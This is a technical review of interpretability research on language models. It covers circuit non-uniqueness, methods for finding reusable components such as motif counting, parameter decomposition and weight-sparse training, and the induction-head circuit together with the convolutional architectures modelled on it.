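The phrase "the agreement circuit" implies that there is only one. The usual procedure cannot test this because, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, it averages the scores over all examples and returns a single circuit, which would hide any difference in how the model processes those examples. Circuits do vary from prompt to prompt, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts one for each input and keeps the components that appear in a chosen share of these circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuits non-unique when two different ones are both faithful to the same task within a set tolerance. In the strong form of non-uniqueness, the two also barely overlap.

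Makou and colleagues studied the problem by varying only how common the words were. In their main task, copying, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, after which it should produce the target. This rule is the same for rare and common words. All the words in a sequence came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture that followed natural frequencies. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions, with newly sampled words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

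In the four larger models, every circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Corrupting a circuit's edges while keeping all others brought accuracy to zero or nearly zero in every model. These circuits were good by the usual standards, yet in the largest model, pairs of circuits from different bands had an average IoU of only 0.37. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four larger models. A researcher with one circuit per band might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

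Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the extraction. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average IoU of 0.39, barely higher than two circuits from different bands. The gap was at most 0.032 in any model, but it was statistically reliable, so word frequency did affect which edges ACDC selected.

To test whether the differing edges had different functions, the researchers started with a core of edges that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, this core gave an accuracy of only 12%. They then added edges from one band's circuit that the core lacked. Accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band that supplied the edges and by 0.733 on the others. The second gain is 97% of the first, a ratio the researchers call transfer efficiency. It was 81% in the smallest model, which performed the task poorly, and 93% to 97% in the rest. A looser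 core, made up of the edges that appeared in at least three conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits in the four larger models.

In another test, which did not depend on the extracted circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a sequence in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted value in at least 94% of cases, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band.

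The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare ones. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Edges also had a small accuracy advantage, of 0.016 to 0.029, when tested on their own band. This advantage was no longer significant under mean ablation and practically vanished under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is weaker evidence than it seems, because zero ablation reduced the three largest models almost to chance, leaving little to compare.

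The researchers tested the method on a known difference, because a method that never found differences would have produced the same results. They trained small transformers in which one cue word called for copying from the prompt and another for recalling an answer memorised in training. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had an IoU of 0.79, and circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.21. Edges from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models where the separation is clear.

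The researchers repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement with another 75 circuits. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" after a clean input such as "The curtains near the scaffold" and after a corrupted version with "curtain" in place of "curtains". The nouns came from different frequency bands. For agreement, the table covers the three bands in which the researchers could match word length.

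| Pythia model | Copying: IoU, same band | Copying: IoU, different bands | Copying: transfer efficiency | Agreement: IoU, same band | Agreement: IoU, different bands | Agreement: transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 94% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 99% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 94% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 96% |
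| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 98% |

Agreement circuits were more stable than copying circuits but still varied. In the 410M model, circuits from different bands overlapped more than those from the same band. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only the 410M model showed a significant advantage (0.019) on a circuit's own band. Rarer nouns did not consistently produce larger circuits, so that pattern seems specific to copying. The researchers did not repeat the residual-stream replacement for agreement, so the conclusion there rests on fewer kinds of evidence.

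Loose evaluation can hide all this. When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Under this looser rule, the core reached 97% in the largest copying model, instead of 12%. A circuit can therefore appear faithful because of edges that the search never selected.

Given these results, low overlap between two tasks' circuits is weaker evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms. If the circuits for agreement and another grammatical task had an IoU of 0.35 in some model, the figure would be hard to interpret until someone had extracted the agreement circuit several times and compared the results. If those extractions also overlapped at only about 0.4, the two tasks could well share a mechanism, but if they overlapped at 0.8, the 0.35 would be evidence of a difference, as low overlap was for the two rules in the small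 transformers. Even then, each circuit should be run on the other's task. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the extractions.

The study covers one family of fairly small models and varies only word frequency, so it doesn't show that low overlap between different tasks is usually an accident of how circuits are extracted. When the researchers ran copying circuits on agreement, accuracy was at most 2% in three of the models and 17% in the smallest, and an agreement circuit scored zero on copying. The study also doesn't establish why so many circuits work. ACDC may choose arbitrarily among edges that each contribute a little, or the model may contain several complete pathways for the same function. Having several pathways would matter for separability, because removing one would leave the function in place.

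## Searching for recurring parts without choosing a task first

Activation patching and its faster variants need a task, a metric and usually a pair of contrasting inputs. A researcher who picks ten tasks can find parts those tasks share, but will miss a part that matters mainly for other tasks. Other methods look for recurring parts in the whole model, or in large collections of circuits, diagrams or examples.

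### Clustering weights and activations

The oldest of these methods treats a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and divides it into clusters that have strong connections inside and weak ones between them. Filan and colleagues were among the first to look for modules in the weights. A common score for such a division is

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m), summed over all pairs i, j in the same cluster,

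where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of the edges at i, and m is the total for the whole graph. The subtracted term is the strength that random wiring would produce. Two triangles joined by a single edge score 0.36 if each triangle is a cluster, and 0 if all six nodes form one cluster.

This works for networks made only of fully connected layers. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 project, explains why it works poorly for transformers. How strongly an attention head connects two tokens depends on the text, so no fixed weight can represent the connection. The size of the graph is also arbitrary, because it depends on the number of tokens. A graph for one token leaves out attention between tokens, while a graph for 500 tokens contains 500 copies of every weight.

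The researchers therefore compared activations in two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They used four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. At ten positions in each text they recorded the vectors in every layer, then measured how closely the vectors from different texts pointed in the same direction. In some layers, the vectors from machine-learning papers were similar to one another, as were those from pieces of Linux kernel code. The vectors from news articles were not very similar. The researchers found no strong evidence for or against modules.

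Even a clearer pattern would have been hard to interpret, because papers on one subject share vocabulary, and two texts can produce similar vectors without using a separate part of the model. The researchers described a more convincing test of separability, which would be to remove everything except the part responsible for writing code and check whether the model then continues a passage of Shakespeare with code. Later methods grouped other things, such as the nodes of known circuits, individual examples or small pieces of the weight matrices.

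### Counting network motifs

Biologists find motifs by counting small wiring patterns in networks of genes that regulate one another and identifying those that are more common than chance would predict. One is the feedforward loop, in which gene a regulates gene b and both regulate gene c. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (Payne and Wagner, 2015) mentions that such patterns are unusually common in organisms as different as bacteria and humans.

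The method takes any directed graph. Three nodes can be wired in 16 different ways, if one includes having no edges at all. A program counts how often each pattern occurs, then rewires the graph at random many times, keeping the number of incoming and outgoing edges at every node, and counts again. The result for each pattern is a z-score,

z = (N_real − mean of N_random) / (standard deviation of N_random).

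If a pattern occurs 100 times in the real graph and 60 times on average in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 8, its z-score is 5.

In February 2026, one researcher applied this method to 99 attribution graphs, comparing each with 1,000 random versions of it. Feedforward loops were over-represented in every graph, with an average z-score of 25.7, and three-node chains were over-represented in 97% of the graphs. Patterns in which two nodes influence each other were under-represented, and none of the graphs contained a cycle. The profiles were similar across all nine categories of prompt, including arithmetic, code and creative writing.

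Much of this seemingly strong evidence for a recurring motif may come from the way the graphs are built. Influence in a transformer runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so two nodes can never influence each other. The researcher meant the random graphs to follow the same rule, but they must have contained patterns with mutual influence, because those patterns had average z-scores of about −15 to −17. If the patterns had been absent from both the real and random graphs, they could not have been under-represented.

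The error matters for feedforward loops too. When all edges point forward, any three nodes that are all connected to one another form a feedforward loop. One of the graphs had 69 nodes and 876 edges. A random graph of that size would contain about 1,100 feedforward loops if its edges could point either way, and about 2,700 if they all had to point forward. A layered graph would therefore appear to have an excess of them even if it had no other structure. The same calculation gives slightly fewer chains in the forward-pointing graph, so it does not explain the excess of chains. The calculation does not account for some nodes having far more edges than others.

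The residual stream probably adds more feedforward loops. If feature A influences B and B influences C, A's output is usually still in the stream when C reads from it, so a direct edge from A to C is likely. Pruning may have a similar effect, since it keeps the nodes that most influence the output, and a node with several routes to the output has more chances to influence it. A fairer test would swap only edges that connect the same two layers, and would compare graphs before and after pruning.

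The features may also distort the count. Many attribution graphs rely on cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks whose features can each write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model whose circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. A motif count would then describe the transcoder's connections instead of the model's.

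### A vocabulary of parts from many circuits

He and colleagues build their modular circuit vocabulary with a method called ModCirc. ModCirc still starts from tasks, but it searches for parts that are not specific to any one of them. Its several steps are meant to meet the five criteria the researchers set for such a vocabulary.

The method converts every task into multiple-choice questions, with a language model writing the wrong answers, so that one token decides each answer. It then scores the model's components by attribution and takes the ten highest-scoring ones in each layer as the task's circuit. It intersects the circuits of every pair of tasks and keeps any overlap of more than one component. These overlaps can be large, so a small neural network learns to divide them. The network moves one component at a time from one part to another and receives a reward if the change improves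 two of the criteria, locality and composability. Finally, a language model describes each part's function from the words that activate it.

One part found in the medical model appeared in the circuits for three of the four test tasks. It was described as "identifying and classifying biological entities and interactions, particularly in health and disease". The researchers also built a vocabulary for GPT-2 small from four ordinary language tasks and tested it on two new tasks with known circuits. It covered 23 of the 25 components in the circuit for sentences with two names and a gift, and 7 of the 8 in the circuit for forming acronyms.

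The reusability scores are harder to interpret because they depend partly on how many components the researchers kept per layer. Raising that number from 5 to 15 increased the scores from about 0.20 to as much as 0.40, since bigger circuits overlap more. The learned division also added little. Without it, reusability on one test task stayed at 0.34 and consistency fell only from 0.33 to 0.31.

The descriptions are often too vague to show that a function is general. In the circuit for two names, "extracting and assessing contextual relevance" covers both heads that copy a name and a head that suppresses one. Nearly the same phrase describes the heads that copy letters into an acronym. A description this broad could fit most attention heads, so its recurrence is weak evidence that the function recurs. The evaluation also did not include removing a part to see which abilities the model lost.

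### Letting the examples form groups

ModCirc assumes that each task has one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this assumption by mixing examples from two tasks. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the tasks were adding numbers and remembering which object was in which box. A prompt might put a key in one box and a rose in another, and the model had to name the contents of one box. The researchers extracted a circuit from each task and another from an equal mixture of the two.

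| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit seems to combine separate mechanisms for the two tasks rather than use one general mechanism for both. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. A circuit can therefore be faithful to several tasks without being a general mechanism.

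A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of one task. The researchers wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three names instead of two, and tested 136 pairs of variants in three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth.

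They address this by grouping the examples before extracting any circuits. For each example, they record which edges account for 99% of the total attribution, compress this record to 20 numbers and sort similar records into clusters. They then extract a circuit from each cluster in the usual way. For mixtures of different tasks, they used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. A mixture of name and copying examples in GPT-2 gave seven clusters, none containing examples from both tasks. The other two mixtures also separated completely by task.

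Within a single task, the criterion produced too many clusters, so the researchers set the number themselves. The clusters matched the variants well in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. In four of these seven pairs, the new circuits also clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

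This method is better at detecting differences than at finding reuse. Two tasks that share a few heads but differ elsewhere end up in different clusters, and the shared heads appear in two circuits. Someone still has to compare those circuits to find the shared heads.

### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights and needs no list of tasks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

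W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input, given by v_c, and writes one direction of output, given by u_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The matrix can be written as a sum of subcomponents in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a sum in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.

To find it, an auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

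m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1,

and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact. One with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, so the output must be the same whether it is present, absent or somewhere in between. Another penalty pushes all importances towards zero. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

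Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They replaced the random choice of r with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 per token. When they kept only the subcomponents rated important, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

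This approach makes reused mechanisms easier to find because it tends not to split them up. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders tend to split one general feature into many narrow ones when more features are available, so a mechanism that serves a hundred contexts could look like a hundred mechanisms. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. Splitting subcomponents doesn't help because the unused copies could be switched back on at any time, and together they would distort the output.

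Many subcomponents had a recognisable role. Some in the second layer respond to forms of "to be", to the word "it" or to words such as "and" and "or". Most were spread over several attention heads, so a search that treats each head as one node would have missed them. In one test, removing two subcomponents reduced the model's probability for a closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, and other closing symbols became more likely than the bracket. These two subcomponents seem to select the type of bracket, while others detect that something needs closing.

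The decomposition is imperfect. The adversary altered only subcomponents rated as unimportant, yet it changed the model's predictions moderately with 20 steps of searching and drastically with 320. The method also returns pieces of single matrices, which the researchers must group to find a circuit that spans layers. Their grouping method considers only pieces that are active at the same token. Attention connects different tokens, so the grouping misses structure in which one layer prepares information at one word and another layer uses it later in the sentence.

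### Training with sparse weights

Another option is to train a model that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

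The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each, searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it, with every other node fixed at its average. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects that a token opens a string and another records whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening token, then copies the type of mark from that token.

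A circuit for nested lists showed that such descriptions can predict mistakes. The circuit estimates depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the sparse model close too few brackets, which is what happened. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests but doesn't prove that they use a similar mechanism. Gao and colleagues say only that sparse and ordinary models plausibly share motifs. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

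A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), confirmed the smaller circuits on two of three tasks and found a weaker advantage on the third. It also showed that the search for the smallest circuit can find one for a rule the model never learned. In a nonsense task, the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. Some nodes also had a different role in the isolated circuit than in the full model. These results are stronger evidence against the search procedure than against sparse training.

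Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one weight at a time, without choosing a task or running a search, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Most weights therefore remain unexplained even in sparse models, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes.

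### Whether a recurring shape has a recurring function

Motif counting considers only the wiring, so its value depends on whether parts with the same wiring also have the same function. Biologists have argued about this for years. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, modelled a pattern in which two genes each regulate the same two others, and concluded that structure does not determine function. Macía, Widder and Solé (2009), in *Specialized or flexible feed-forward loop motifs*, found that feedforward loops with the same wiring can respond in different ways, though some responses are more likely than others.

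Payne and Wagner exhaustively tested whether a circuit's wiring determines its function in a simple model of three genes. Each gene is either on or off, and a table of rules determines its next state from the current state of all three. They ran all 16,777,216 possible sets of rules, which correspond to 104 different wirings. They defined a function as one or more pairs of a starting state and the stable state it leads to. Every wiring could perform at least 12 functions, and the feedforward loop could perform 64. 77% of the functions were possible with more than one wiring. Counting parts by the shape of their wiring can therefore group parts that do different things and separate parts that do the same thing.

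Their definition of function is open to dispute. Three genes with no connections can also perform 64 functions, because the definition considers only where the genes end up and ignores how quickly they get there. Biologists value the feedforward loop largely because it can delay or speed up a response. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, used broader measures, such as the lengths of the cycles a circuit can enter, and concluded that wiring does determine fundamental properties of a circuit's behaviour.

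That defence helps little with transformers. Each layer runs once per token, so a feedforward loop inside a single pass has no response time to adjust and no cycle to enter. Its behaviour depends on how the last node combines its inputs. Suppose features A and B are each 0 or 1 and both feed into C. If C = A + B, either input is enough to activate C. If C = max(0, A + B − 1), C needs both. On a prompt where A and B are both 1, the two versions have identical edges in an attribution graph, because a small change in A or B has the same effect on C in each. Removing B distinguishes them, because C stays active in the first version and falls to zero in the second. Bushnaq and colleagues note more generally that such graphs record how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them.

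The sparse models of Gao and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because their weights are readable. Besides the circuit for closing strings, the researchers examined one that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. An early head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and copies the type. Both circuits use a marker to find an earlier token, then copy other information from it. They therefore share an operation as well as wiring, though two circuits are a small sample.

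## The induction circuit and the short convolutions modelled on it

Ordinary transformers contain an induction circuit, which works like the two circuits from Gao and colleagues' sparse models. The evidence for it is stronger than for any other structure that spans layers. It consists of two attention heads in different layers. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B when A occurs again. For instance, in a novel that has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", it raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

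### How two heads continue a pattern

The text A B C A, which should continue with B, can show the mechanism. Suppose the residual stream has only six coordinates. The first three identify the token, with (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The other three start at zero.

The earlier head, a previous-token head, attends to the token directly before the current one and copies that token's identity into the three free coordinates. At B it writes (1, 0, 0), which records that A came just before. The later head, the induction head, takes its query from the first three coordinates of the current token, which are (1, 0, 0) at the second A. It takes its keys from the coordinates the previous-token head wrote.

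| Position | Token | Coordinates 1–3 (identity) | Coordinates 4–6 (mark, used as key) | Query · key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Only position 2 matches. If the head multiplies these scores by ten before converting them into proportions, position 2 receives over 99.9% of the attention. The head then copies the identity stored there, (0, 1, 0), to the second A, and the model predicts B. In a real model the identities and marks are directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the match is less exact.

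A single attention layer cannot work this way. The score between two tokens depends only on what each contains and where they are, and in the first layer B contains nothing about the token before it. For example, A B D C A should continue with B, and A C D B A should continue with C. Both texts contain the same tokens, so without information about position, a head at the last A would return the same mixture for both. Position helps only if the right token is always at the same distance. Attending to the first A does not help either, because tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, and B comes later.

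The limit is practical, because one layer can gather most of the text into a single vector, and the MLP block can then compute the answer (Allen-Zhu, 2025, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1). In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer model needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, while 16 were enough for a two-layer model.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Researchers at Anthropic first found the circuit in small models with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for it in 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers, at many points during training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They could not trace the weights of models this large, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. In their test, the model reads a sequence of random tokens twice. During the second copy, an induction head attends to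 the token that followed the current one in the first copy (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). Because the tokens are random, memorised phrases cannot produce this result.

They also measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Their score was the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th, where the loss is −ln P and P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The score was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the correct token gets roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

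Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was only 1–2% of the way through training. The change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models never developed induction heads and never learned much from context. As one would expect from the circuit, the models got better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

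Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too. Their evidence was strongest for small models without MLP blocks, where deleting these heads removed almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLP blocks, the deletions showed that the heads clearly contributed, but only suggested that they were the main contributor. They did not delete heads in the largest models. The shared timing is also weaker evidence than the number of models implies, because all of them, apart from a few runs on another dataset, saw the same tokens in the same order.

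In the 40-layer model, some heads that met the definition did more than copy literally. One attended to the matching words in earlier English, French or German versions of a sentence. Another handled invented phrases built from templates, such as a month followed by an animal. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". Overall, it put about 65% of its attention on examples of the right type. Olsson and colleagues described both behaviours as looser versions of the same rule, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one.

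### How later work has revised the account

Recent work still supports the circuit itself. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined. The models' best heads scored between 0.869 and 0.978 on prefix matching, where a random head would score about 0.011. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the principle of marking tokens with their context and then searching for a match.

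How much the circuit contributes to in-context learning is less certain. In *Reading Without a Reader*, deleting the top induction head damaged a model's ability to complete repeated sequences, but deleting the MLP block in the same layer did about as much damage or more. In the smallest model, the losses were 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the block. These were zero ablations, which can exaggerate a component's importance, and an MLP block is much larger than one head. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the circuit's two heads as a self-contained module.

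*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) presents a more direct challenge. Its training method, HAPAX, omits from the loss every token that the induction circuit could have predicted, so the model gains nothing by learning to copy. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads, and the sudden change in training disappeared. They could still learn tasks from a few examples when the answer did not appear in the prompt. The coincidence in timing that Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence that induction heads cause this kind of learning. Models trained normally might still use induction heads for it, since HAPAX may force a model to learn another method.

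Part of the disagreement is about what counts as in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates. It tested an ordinary model, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs the same layers several times. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks with a few examples more than removing induction heads did. But induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens in a text in the grown and looped models. Olsson and colleagues had measured the prediction of later tokens, so their hypothesis is more plausible for that than for learning a task from examples.

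The circuit also does more than copy the most recent match. Suppose A has occurred three times in a text, followed twice by B and once by C. Strict counting gives B a probability of 2/3 and every token that has not yet followed A a probability of zero. Language models from before neural networks avoided such zeros by smoothing, for example with

P(B after A) = (n_AB + α) / (n_A + αV),

where n_AB counts how often B followed A, n_A counts the occurrences of A, V is the size of the vocabulary and α is a small constant. With ten possible tokens and α = 0.5, B gets 2.5/8 = 0.31 and each unseen token gets 0.5/8 = 0.06. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can do something similar if its attention is spread over several partial matches. Trained models did use such smoothing. When a start-of-text token was present, they behaved as though they had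 added a constant to every count. Without one, they blended the evidence from longer and shorter matches.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Token-by-token copying does not explain translation well, because a word and its translation often split into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each and found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words.

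Their test uses words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The model reads random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the whole first half. The researchers took a head's output at the last token before the second "w" and inserted it into the corrupted run. A head that copies one token at a time should help the model predict "w" there. If the insertion also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head has probably carried information about the whole word. They averaged this effect over 1,024 names and other multi-token entities.

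The heads that scored highest on this test were concentrated in the early and middle layers and attended to the last token of a word, where models tend to store its meaning. Most of them were not the heads that copied single random tokens, though a few did some of both. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", a token induction head attends to the first token, "window", and a concept induction head attends to the last, "ane".

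The researchers then disabled each group of heads by replacing its output with its average output. The prompts contained a list of ten words followed by a second list that translated, repeated or transformed the first. In Llama-2-7B, disabling concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect literal copying. With token heads disabled, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. Either group of heads could copy English words, so disabling one group did not impair that task. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but in Pythia-6.9B the effect of disabling token heads was less clear.

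With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and reordering the rest. Llama-3-8B replaced a short Python loop with a one-line equivalent. The models lost the exact wording but kept the meaning, which is good evidence for separability. It also explains why a copying test that uses only ordinary English might find no effect from removing induction heads.

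### Whether the function is linguistic

The standard test for token induction uses random sequences, so the function cannot depend on grammar or meaning. *Reading Without a Reader* therefore treats induction as a general way of routing information. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) looked for induction heads in models that process speech as well as text. Heads that matched prefixes strongly on random sequences also did so on well-formed inputs.

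This generality matches the substitution symmetry of language. If two names swap places throughout a text, the marks and the copied token change with them, and the circuit needs no separate weights for each name. Olsson and colleagues similarly observe that the rule applies whatever A and B are. The circuit can ignore exceptions to this symmetry, such as the names that usually follow "Queen", because it relies on the current text.

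The induction circuit therefore passes the test of generality, but it isn't specific to language. It is useful for written language because names and phrases recur, and for computer programs because variable names do too. Concept induction is closer to a linguistic function. It depends on word boundaries and meanings, and Feucht and colleagues found that its output represents a word's meaning independently of the language. But it contributes to recalling words, and these experiments don't connect it to grammar.

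### Replacing the first head with a convolution

The previous-token head moves information forward by one position, which is one of the simplest possible convolutions. For a sequence of vectors x, a filter that covers the current token and the three before it computes

y_t = w₀x_t + w₁x_{t−1} + w₂x_{t−2} + w₃x_{t−3}.

With weights (0, 1, 0, 0), the convolution outputs the preceding token's vector at every position. An attention head gets the same result by comparing each token with all earlier ones, which takes about 8.4 million comparisons in a text of 4,096 tokens. A fixed filter cannot perform the second step of the circuit, because the position of the matching token varies from text to text.

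Olsson and colleagues used this fact to test their hypothesis. In what they called a smeared-key architecture, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1},

where α is a single trainable number for each head and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 0, A's key moves to B's position. A query for A then finds B directly, and one head can do the work of two. The formula is a convolution over the keys with two weights that add up to one.

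If induction drives in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should acquire that ability, and they did. Models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. The researchers copied key smearing from the induction circuit to run an experiment, not to improve transformers. This is stronger evidence than the shared timing alone, because they changed the architecture and in-context learning changed as predicted. For large models, the results show only that making induction easier is enough to make in-context learning improve earlier.

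### From H3 to Mamba

The operation entered practical designs through attempts to do without attention. A state space model reads a text from left to right and keeps a running state of fixed size, which it updates at each token:

x_i = Ax_{i−1} + Bu_i, y_i = Cx_i,

where u is the input, x the state and y the output. Such models are cheap to run on long texts, but at the time they predicted language less well than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two tasks based on the work of Olsson and colleagues. One asks for the token that followed a special symbol earlier in the sequence. In the other, associative recall, the model sees pairs such as a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 and then "a", and should answer "2".

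Their layer, H3, has a component in which A is a shift matrix, which moves every entry of the state down by one place. The state then holds the most recent inputs, [u_i, u_{i−1}, u_{i−2}, …], and multiplying it by C gives a weighted sum of them. That is a short convolution whose weights are the entries of C. The full layer computes

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V correspond to queries, keys and values, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. When H3 reads "2" in the example, the shifted key indicates that "a" came just before, and the first multiplication lets "2" into a second component that stores it. At the next "a", multiplication by the query lets the stored value out. One layer thus carries out both steps of induction.

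| Model | Special-symbol task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

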